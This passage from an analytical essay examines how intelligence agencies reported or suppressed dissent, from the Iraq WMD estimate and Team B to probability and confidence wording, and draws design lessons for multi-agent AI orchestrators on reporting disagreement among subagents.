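Some of the uncertainty was already missing from the key judgments of the classified version, which included the flat statement that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts told the committee they would have preferred to qualify it, as the body of the estimate did. The full text ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, which the commission thought would encourage readers to stop at the key judgments. The admission that agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

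### What the public learned of the dissents

The white paper named none of the dissenting agencies, and each dissent lost something different:

- **State Department:** The classified key judgments directed readers to the department's alternative view, printed at the end. The public version omitted it and attributed the nuclear judgment to "most analysts".
- **Energy Department:** The classified key judgments named the department and gave its view of the tubes. In the public version, "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons.
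- **Air Force:** The classified footnote explained that the drone's small size suggested reconnaissance. The public version cut the footnote, leaving only the phrase "most analysts" to suggest that anyone disagreed.

The missing names mattered because the Energy Department and the Air Force were the government's leading experts on the questions they disputed. A reader who saw only "most" and "some" could reasonably have sided with the larger group.

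Officials told the Senate committee that they never identify disagreements between agencies in public documents, because a foreign government could learn which cover story sounds plausible. That concern is reasonable in general, but it is a poor explanation here, because the white paper had already disclosed that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Iraq would have learned little more from seeing the Energy Department named.

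The estimate listed ways Iraq could deliver biological agents, and the public white paper added that Iraq might use them against "the U.S. Homeland". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added the phrase.

Most of the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told reporters that all of them did, but the Carnegie Endowment lists some that made it look less dangerous. For instance, the public version left out a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. These exceptions make it somewhat less likely that the changes followed a single plan to exaggerate, but they don't make the public version reflect the agencies'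 doubts any more accurately.

### The President's briefs and speeches

A summary of the estimate, written for the President, included the State Department's dissent. The department judged that the evidence showed "at most, a limited" effort to rebuild the nuclear programme. The President also received a daily intelligence brief, whose short articles had been covering Iraq's weapons since well before the estimate.

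The commission, which saw a limited selection of these articles, found that the brief had the same faults as the estimate, but worse. The articles often failed to signal uncertainty, and some headlines were more alarming than the text below them. The articles also attributed claims to multiple sources when nearly all the information came from one. Repetition made this worse, because the answer to one official's follow-up question often went out as another article, which other readers might mistake for new evidence. The commission's published findings describe the briefs as a whole and do not trace what happened to each dissent.

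Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 that experts disagreed about the tubes. The doubts about the drones received less acknowledgement in public speeches, partly because of an order for mapping software.

An Iraqi purchasing agent had tried to buy autopilots for the drones, along with software containing maps of the United States. From this, the agencies inferred in the estimate that Iraq was considering attacks on American territory. While they were still negotiating the text, a CIA analyst found that the supplier's website had offered the software with the autopilots, as the agent claimed, so the order might have been a mistake. Several CIA analysts wanted softer wording. Tenet heard of their concern only after the final approval meeting and left the text unchanged, because coordination was over and the new information was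 unconfirmed.

On October 7, President George W. Bush warned in a speech in Cincinnati that Iraq was exploring ways to use drones against the United States. At least one CIA analyst had recommended cutting the passage. By March 2003, days before the invasion, the CIA was telling policymakers that an Iraqi order for mapping software covering the United States might have been inadvertent.

### One source, almost a hundred reports

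The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, but would not let American officers interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him.

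Three other sources each provided one report that appeared to support the story. The Defense Department had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew that source's report. Analysts began using the report again two months later, and both the estimate and Powell's speech included it. The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Another of the three sources withdrew his claim in October 2003.

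Analysts reading CIA reports usually could not tell whether several of them came from the same source. The commission stressed the need to "distinguish corroboration from repetition". Foreign intelligence services could create the same problem when they exchanged reports without identifying the sources, because each might take the other's report as confirmation. Similarly, five subagents that cite five different web pages may all be relying on one press release.

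### Doubts that did not reach Powell

Some CIA officers doubted Curveball well before Powell's speech. Their warnings became weaker as they moved up the agency:

1. In autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator.
2. On December 19, an officer from that division told a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst argued that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source.
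3. A memo drafted the next day, meant for briefing the deputy director, John McLaughlin, gave five reasons to believe Curveball. It mentioned "legitimate questions" about him and noted that the foreign service "may now be downgrading" its opinion, but left out the suspicion that he was lying.
4. The division chief told the commission that he warned McLaughlin personally and raised the problem with Tenet the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball.

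Powell spent days before the speech removing doubtful claims, but the commission found no evidence that anyone told him about these doubts. In *Case Study*, the commission writes that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it rose through the agency.

Some officials knew about Curveball's problems but not that the judgment on biological weapons depended on him, while others knew how much depended on him but denied having heard of the problems. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, conflicting figures were harder to catch when they arrived in separate reports. But a few CIA weapons analysts knew both about the problems and how much depended on Curveball, and trusted him anyway, so better communication would have solved only part of the problem.

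Like Sam Adams in 1967, the doubters worked inside the CIA and had no agency to file a footnote for them.

### Did anyone put pressure on the analysts?

Both inquiries looked for political pressure and found no evidence that it had changed the analysts' judgments on Iraq's weapons. The analysts told the commission that they had believed what they wrote.

This finding covers only part of the process. The commission took no testimony under oath and had no authority to blame individuals, and its mandate did not include how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put off comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence until a later phase of its work, and the White House refused to show it the President's daily briefs.

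The commission did find pressure to conform inside the agencies. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. Among all CIA analysts the figure was 23%, so the problem was not limited to Iraq. After the invasion, two analysts at the centre pressed for corrections, one on biological and one on chemical weapons. Both said their managers then made them leave.

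### What better reporting could have changed

The classified estimate included the nuclear dissents under the dissenting agencies' names, and the majority still got the answer wrong. Printing a dissent shows readers that a question is open, but it does not make the majority re-examine the evidence. The people judging the rocket theory could have settled much of the argument about the tubes by looking up the Nasser rocket's dimensions.

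Better reporting could have shown readers more accurately how solid the judgments were. Members of Congress could have learned that the four all-source agencies were evenly divided on the tubes, and the public could have learned that the government's nuclear experts rejected the centrifuge theory. Powell could have dropped Curveball's claims from the speech. It is impossible to tell from the two inquiries whether any of this would have changed the decision to go to war.

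No agency dissented on whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, so there was no such dissent to reveal. The closest was a disagreement over the size of the chemical stockpile. Analysts at the Army's ground intelligence centre believed that Iraq still had only 10 to 100 metric tons, well below the estimate's upper figure of 500. The DIA, which represented the centre in the negotiations, accepted the higher range because it thought the wording was cautious enough. The white paper then dropped the admission that agencies had "little specific information" about the stockpile. When an agency accepts a caveat instead of a footnote and a later editor cuts the caveat, readers of the edited version may see no sign of the agency's doubts.

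Every agency agreed on the chemical and biological judgments, but readers still needed to know what the evidence was. The belief that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested largely on satellite photographs of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move them. Analysts thought they were seeing more of these trucks in 2002. But the United States had begun photographing suspect sites much more often that spring, so some or all of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. A sentence describing this evidence would have helped readers, as would one explaining that the claim about mobile biological laboratories depended on one man whom American intelligence had been unable to question.

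Even full disclosure would not have told the agencies that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the weapons, a fact few Iraqis knew. The commission accepted that suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's history, but faulted the agencies for treating that suspicion as close to certain. It thought they could have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

The agencies' judgments also influenced one another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. After Curveball's reports on biological weapons, they reasoned that a country hiding those was probably hiding chemical weapons too. The estimate recorded no dissent on chemical weapons partly because these reports, which were fabricated, had persuaded the analysts most likely to dissent.

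## Do red cells and devil's advocates make up for missing dissent?

In 2002 no US agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so printing every dissent would have left those two judgments unchallenged. One remedy is to assign someone to challenge judgments that nobody disputes. Intelligence agencies have tried this since the 1970s, and some AI systems now make one agent the critic. An assigned critic can expose a weak assumption, but is a poor substitute for reporting what analysts or agents found.

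### Holding a view and being told to argue it

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the main judgment and, unlike a dissenter, may not believe the argument. A red cell or rival team works separately from the usual drafters, and its members may or may not believe what they write.

In the factory example, the fifth subagent is a dissenter because it found the 1991 soil survey. A devil's advocate would be an extra agent told to argue that the land is contaminated. It might notice that the 2019 assessors took no samples at the paint shop, or it might only write that old records are often incomplete, which is true of almost any factory. A rival team would be a second set of subagents that investigates the site without seeing the first set's work.

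The difference affects how much an objection proves. By Bayes' rule, an objection changes the odds that the majority is wrong as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(objection if the majority is wrong) ÷ P(objection if the majority is right)

Suppose the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and a dissenter who is free to agree or object does object in 60% of those cases, but in only 20% of the cases where the majority is right. When this dissenter objects, the chance that the majority is wrong rises from 10% to 25%. When a devil's advocate who has to object every time does so, the chance stays at 10%. A reader can still learn from the content of the devil's advocate's objection if it points to something they can check, such as the gap in the 2019 sampling.

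### A proposal for artificial dissent

American interest in devil's advocates grew after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Two days before the attack, a joint US intelligence report had called major hostilities unlikely. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that the agencies needed an automatic way to challenge a consensus. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) describes the attempt to create one.

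In January 1974 Colby's deputy, General Daniel Graham, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested doing the same for National Intelligence Estimates that passed unanimously year after year. He said the advocate's dissent could go in an annex, "clearly labeled as an artificial position".

Many of the officials Colby's staff interviewed disliked the idea. Some thought the role pushed people towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knew they were playing a part. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that "it is rash to make the assumption that they are invariably wrong".

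Richard Shryock, who led the staff's reviews of intelligence failures, thought the challenge should help analysts and did not need to reach policymakers. The challenger's fresh perspective would be useful even without the analysts' expertise. An analyst can investigate a speculative objection and discard it before policymakers have to worry about it.

In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. The officer would also seek out people who really disagreed, which would have helped bring out existing dissent. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

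### Team B and the direction of a challenge

The following year, a rival team challenged the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed the estimates understated the Soviet build-up. It had some grounds, since the estimates of the mid-1960s had predicted too few Soviet missiles. George H. W. Bush, Colby's successor, agreed to let outside experts study the same data as the official analysts.

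The experiment involved three "B Teams", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Two studied technical questions, missile accuracy and air defences. The committee found their exchanges with the official analysts constructive. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one usually called Team B.

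The committee criticised the third team because its members came from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which settled the outcome in advance. The team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when its job was to produce alternative ones. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Details then leaked to the press in a garbled, one-sided form.

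Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that a team meant to find out why estimates had been too low should consist of people who thought they were too low. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without deciding which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

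Later evidence went heavily against Team B. Virtually all its criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, concludes Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | About 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviets would field one | They did not |
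| Military effort | Growing at an increasing pace | Soviet leaders had just slowed it, and kept it slow for nine years |
| Soviet aims within ten years | Possibly enough superiority to challenge the West directly | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament |

Team B also treated missing evidence as a warning. American intelligence had no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and the team found this ominous. Some analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq in 2002, taking contrary evidence as a sign of deception.

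The official estimates were often wrong in the same direction, though by less. From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The most useful challenge in 1976 might therefore have come from people who thought the estimates were too high, but nobody convened such a team. The WMD Commission drew this lesson in 2005, when it recommended contrarian groups but warned against having them only take a harder line.

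The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes in method that Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. A team can be right about a flaw in the analysts' method and still make worse forecasts than the analysts.

Team B's members believed what they wrote, so their dissent was real, but the organisers had chosen them because they held that view. A reader who learned only that independent experts had found a larger threat would have overrated the evidence. An AI system has the same problem if its designer tells a critic agent to look only for signs of contamination, because that critic will never report that the other agents have exaggerated a risk.

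### The Israeli unit before October 2023

Israel has a permanent devil's advocate unit inside military intelligence. A commission of inquiry recommended the unit after the 1973 war to question the analysts' conclusions. It is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for an opposing view.

A history of the unit, which INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviewed in January 2024, describes how the unit's job of unsettling analysts strains its relations with them and can leave it without access to their discussions. Its few members also cannot read everything the analysts read, so their objections may miss important details. The historians found that the unit's effectiveness depended greatly on how much the head of military intelligence trusted its leader. They recommend combining confrontation with dialogue, so that analysts see a challenge as help with their work.

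Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that by 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists. Bar (2024) adds in *7 October* that its commander's rank had also fallen, and judges that the unit had lost its relevance.

The unit's head nevertheless gave four warnings shortly before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two were papers sent to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and two were presentations at intelligence meetings on September 26 and 27, the second with the head of military intelligence present. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal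 relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on December 3, after the attack, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. Hanauer and Connell rely on the same broadcast, so their study does not independently confirm it. The September papers would be better evidence of how specific the warnings were. As the letter describes it, the argument to commanders was based on Hamas's political reasons for fighting and did not include a date or method of attack.

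Other warnings came from people who had seen Hamas preparing. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas fighters had practised a captured plan for a large attack and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Border sentries reported men with maps examining the ground near the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. One senior commander threatened a sentry with a court martial for continuing to raise it.

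Israel therefore had both kinds of opposition, and its leaders acted on neither. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger devil's advocate unit would have changed the leaders' minds. The two kinds could have supported each other, since the unit offered a reason for Hamas to attack and the sergeant had evidence that it could. But a permanent devil's advocate is easy to discount because listeners expect it to disagree. The letter suggests that the officer meant the warning seriously, but leaders could not have known that from the unit's name.

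### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered the creation of the CIA's Red Cell within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, dates the order to the day after the attacks, and Marchio dates it to two days after. Tenet wanted a small group that would think unconventionally, and its papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". The cell began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. Clement credits it with challenging assumptions and imagining unlikely scenarios.

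Two of the cell's papers from March 2003 were about what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. A reader could use such a paper to prepare for an event without believing it likely. This makes the cell hard to evaluate, because a scenario may have been worth considering even if it never happened. Marchio calls the cell a success but does not measure its effect on any judgment.

The Red Cell was already a year old when the agencies wrote their 2002 estimate on Iraq, but having it did not lead to a dissent on chemical or biological weapons or get the doubts about Curveball to Colin Powell. Imagining alternatives is a different job from reporting a colleague's doubts about a source.

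### What experiments on people have measured

Psychologists have compared real and role-played dissent more directly. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had groups discuss a problem with a member who argued for a minority position. This member sincerely held the position in some groups and played devil's advocate in others. The study tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The other members produced more and better ideas with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

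Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments looks more favourable to devil's advocacy. It found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere disagreement. The outcomes differed too, as Schwenk's studies scored decisions and Nemeth's experiment scored the thinking that dissent provoked. Together the results suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no criticism when nobody disagrees, but worse than a real dissenter.

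People may respond to a sincere dissenter partly because sincerity takes courage. That courage is less likely to influence a language model reading two reports, so Nemeth's result may not carry over to orchestrators. It is more likely to apply to the people who read the orchestrators' answers.

### When one agent plays the critic

A designer can easily add a critic agent by changing a prompt, but the prompt does not give it new evidence or different training. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs and reinforce one another's errors, which creates a false consensus. A critic that runs on the same model as the other agents may overlook the same mistake.

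A devil's advocate may also find fault with correct answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 solve school maths problems, then told it to look for problems in its answers and improve them. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. The model had no new information in either round, so the instruction to find problems led it to change right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

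*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of having models debate. In one, an agent was assigned to oppose another agent's answer. This method did much better when the researchers told the agents to agree most of the time, and it could then beat every non-debate method in the comparison. Opposition seems to have been more useful when the critic could also concede.

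A broader test in 2025, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, covered five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four models. Despite using more computation, debate often failed to beat a single model that reasoned step by step or took the most common of its own answers. Results improved when the debate included different models. The study tested debate as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of a critic. Newer models may also be better at detecting when their own objections are weak.

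These results suggest that changing the model is better than changing only the role. Chen's finding that answers from different models share fewer errors than repeated answers from one model supports this, although Chen did not test role prompts. A role can also give an agent unearned authority, as happened in the medical audit by Zhu and colleagues.

Giving agents different sources can supply a missing fact, which a new role or a new model cannot do. In the evacuation problem from HiddenBench, only the agent that knew the river's height could say whether the bridge to West City was safe. A critic could have raised the question, but more argument over the facts that all the agents shared would not have answered it. Different sources also produce disagreements that someone can trace to a document, as with the two revenue figures in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

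Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, propose that AI tools for teams of human researchers should routinely raise counter-arguments and outlying data, so that no team member has to take the social risk of challenging a colleague. Their paper does not test the idea. The benefit would apply to people rather than subagents, which have no careers to protect, although agents often give way to a majority for other reasons.

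Timing matters too. Wang and Kuang cite earlier experiments in which AI suggestions encouraged confirmation bias when people saw them before doing their own analysis, but served as a useful check afterwards. If AI agents react similarly, a critic should see the subagents' reports only after they are complete. Some of the officials in 1974 wanted a devil's advocate before drafting, and others wanted one afterwards.

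### Keeping an objection separate from a finding

Adding a critic could make an orchestrator's false consensus harder to spot. The orchestrator might drop the 1991 survey, ask the critic for an objection, and write that "an adversarial review raised the general possibility of historical contamination". The buyer would see that someone had argued the other side and probably assume that the answer included the strongest contrary evidence.

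The critic should therefore run after the subagents' findings are on record, and it needs a narrower task than "disagree". In the factory case, the orchestrator could give it the draft answer and all five reports, and ask which evidence bears on the soil beside the paint shop. The critic could then discover that the 2019 assessment doesn't bear on that soil. It should also be free to reply that it found no serious objection, because otherwise its objections become as uninformative as those of a devil's advocate who always has to object.

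The final answer should say where each point came from, as Graham proposed for the artificial dissents of 1974:

> **Finding, from the subagent that read the seller's papers:** A 1991 survey found solvent beside the former paint shop, and the papers record no clean-up.
>
> **Challenge, from an agent assigned to criticise this answer:** The 2019 assessment included no samples taken at the paint shop, so it cannot show that the solvent has gone.

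The challenge makes the finding more useful here because it explains why the reassuring 2019 assessment does not settle the matter. If the fifth subagent had never opened the seller's papers, the critic could still have pointed out the gap in the sampling, but the buyer would not have known that anyone had found solvent there.

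## How can probability and confidence be stated so that a split stays visible?

Vague wording can hide a disagreement even from the people who agreed to use it. Sherman Kent discovered this in 1951, while serving on the board that drafted national estimates. That March, the board judged in NIE 29-51 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind.

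In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls putting the odds of an attack at about 65 to 35 in favour. This surprised the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the board had approved the others "with no real agreement at all".

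The board had produced a false consensus without omitting anything. An orchestrator can do the same by summarising one subagent's 80% and another's 20% as "a real possibility". Numbers help, but a single number for the whole team can hide a split just as thoroughly.

### Words with numbers attached

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the board a fixed vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, so they cut the list to five. They also wanted writers to reserve "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

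Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. They added that many readers would take away only a general impression, however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent accepted the point about readers with regret, and gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate.

A survey from the same period, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how far people already agreed by asking 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each of 41 expressions meant. For "probably", 90% of the analysts came within ten percentage points of the most common answer, which was 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% did. Offices filled in the questionnaire informally, so colleagues may have compared answers, and people who disliked the idea of using numbers probably did not reply.

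Intelligence Community Directive 203 now requires analysts to use a scale when they express a likelihood. The table compares ODNI's seven ranges with those in Kent's chart and those Wark drew from the survey, matched by the nearest equivalent phrase.

| Directive 203 | Range | Kent | Wark's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 2–12% | n/a |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | n/a | n/a |
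| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 20–40% | 10–30% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–60% | n/a |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 63–87% | 60–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 87–99% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 87–99% | 80–100% |

A scale helps only readers who know it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from United Nations climate reports. Readers took the official phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the reports' writers intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

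Analysts may not use the scale much either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used it. The article proposes four broader categories, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Broader categories would be easier to use, but they would let more people with different views choose the same word.

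The existing verbal probability terms are already broad. Two subagents that put the risk of contamination at 22% and 44% could both write "unlikely", although a buyer might reasonably ignore the lower risk and pay to reduce the higher one. Kent noticed that "unlikely" also makes a 30% chance of something important sound easy to dismiss, when it is highly significant. A language model can write a percentage as easily as a word, so an orchestrator has little reason not to give both.

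### Likelihood is not confidence

Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%. They agree on the likelihood, but the first person has much better grounds for that estimate. Intelligence analysts express this difference with a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high. Under Directive 203, confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

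The distinction has been hard to apply. A research paper completed in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024) argues that the agencies never properly defined confidence levels. Most used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

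The paper also casts doubt on whether the two measures can be fully separated. In its example, analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The combination makes no sense, because evidence too weak for confidence is also too weak for near certainty. The paper lists four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. It calls for more study before the agencies choose.

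In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. Using different symbols avoided some of the confusion, but the agency later dropped the scheme.

The more serious problem for an orchestrator is that "moderate confidence", like "probably clean", can describe either a team that is mildly unsure or one that disagrees. The orchestrator should therefore give a reason beside the label, such as "the groundwater tests came from only two wells" or "one subagent found contrary evidence".

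### What an average leaves out

Suppose four of five agents put the probability of a loss at 0.1 and the fifth puts it at 0.9. Their average is:

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 5 = 0.26

Five agents that each say 0.26 have the same average. A reader who sees only the average would treat the two teams alike, although the first gives the reader an option that the second does not.

Suppose a precaution that costs 30 would entirely prevent a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss is 0.26, the expected loss is 26, so the precaution is not worth taking. But suppose the reader can check the dissenter's evidence before deciding. The check has a 0.2 chance of showing that the dissenter is right, in which case the probability of the loss is 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.1.

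| Choice | Cost if the dissenter is right (chance 0.2) | Cost if the dissenter is wrong (chance 0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the precaution | 90 | 10 | 26 |
| Take the precaution | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Check first, then decide | 30 | 10 | 14 |

Checking the dissenter's evidence reduces the expected cost from 26 to 14, so the check is worth up to 12 to the reader. When every agent on the team agrees on 0.26, there is no dissenting evidence to check.

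The 0.2 comes from giving all five agents equal weight, which may be a mistake. If the dissenter's chance of being right is q, the check is worth 60q when q is at most 0.25. Above that, the reader would take the precaution even without the check, so the check is worth 20(1 − q) because it might show that the precaution is unnecessary. Even at 7%, the figure from simple arithmetic for a lone dissenter among five, the check is worth 4.2. It is worth most, 15, when q is 0.25 and the reader has no reason to prefer either taking or skipping the precaution.

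A test that settled whether the loss would occur would be worth up to 18.2 to either reader, because it would cut the expected cost from 26 to 7.8. But such tests are often expensive or impossible, particularly when the loss is in the future. The split team's reader knows of a narrower question to investigate, such as whether anyone removed the solvent after the 1991 survey.

Other summary numbers don't solve the problem. The median of the split team is 0.1, the same as for a team that unanimously says 0.1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.32 for the split team and zero for the united one, so it reveals that the agents disagree but not which agent disagrees or why. With only five subagents, an orchestrator can simply report the estimates:

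> Contamination is unlikely (26% on average), but the subagents are split. Four put it at 10%. The one that read the seller's papers puts it at 90%, because a 1991 survey found solvent beside the paint shop. Confidence in the average is low because the answer depends on whether anyone removed the solvent. A disposal record or a new borehole could settle that.

The likelihood and the confidence level are in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires, and the buyer can see what to check.

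### Two levels of confidence in one claim about Russia

ODNI's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) states that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. The agencies also agreed that Putin "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in that claim and the NSA had moderate confidence.

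The difference appeared in the key judgments, under the agencies' names, but it was nearly hidden. According to CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the first draft combined the claim with two better-supported ones about Putin's goals. At the only in-person coordination meeting, the NSA and a few other participants objected to giving all three high confidence. The drafters then moved the disputed claim into its own sentence. An orchestrator that attaches one confidence level to a paragraph of findings can hide a weak finding in the same way.

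Readers in 2017 could see that the NSA was less sure, but the published text did not explain why. The review says that the classified assessment emphasised a single CIA report supporting the claim, and that the objectors cited the narrow source base, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of a different conclusion. Under the assessment's own definitions, high-confidence judgments generally had "high-quality information from multiple sources". The review concluded that the claim did not merit high confidence and that the NSA's rating fitted the standards better.

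The CIA's drafters already knew the crucial report, but most of the other participants first saw it at or just before the meeting. Some of the difference in confidence may therefore have come from how long each side had to examine it.

The three ratings did not show every doubt. Two senior leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia wanted to remove the claim because it was weakly supported and unnecessary, but the CIA's "high confidence" rating did not show their objection. The drafters also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The agency heads excluded the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Defense Intelligence Agency from the work, so "all three agencies agree" was true only of the agencies the heads had chosen to ask.

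The review disputed the assessment's confidence level but praised much of the analysis and, on the seventh of its eight pages, called the assessment as a whole "defensible". John Ratcliffe, by then the CIA's director, had ordered the review. The Japan Times reports that when he released it, he did not mention its support for the earlier conclusion and instead accused Obama-era officials of having "manipulated intelligence". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accuses him of encouraging the rewriting of history. A reader who relied on Ratcliffe's announcement would have mistaken a dispute over "high" and "moderate" confidence for a rejection of the whole assessment.

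### The agencies' changing views on COVID-19

The agencies have disagreed more fundamentally about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. ODNI's August 2021 *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that all of them considered both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory-related incident plausible, but that they differed over which was more likely.

| Date | Natural exposure | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
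|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | The National Intelligence Council and four agencies (low confidence) | One agency (moderate confidence) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | The Council and four agencies | The Energy Department and the FBI | The CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | The Council and four agencies | The CIA (low confidence), the Energy Department and the FBI | Apparently one agency |

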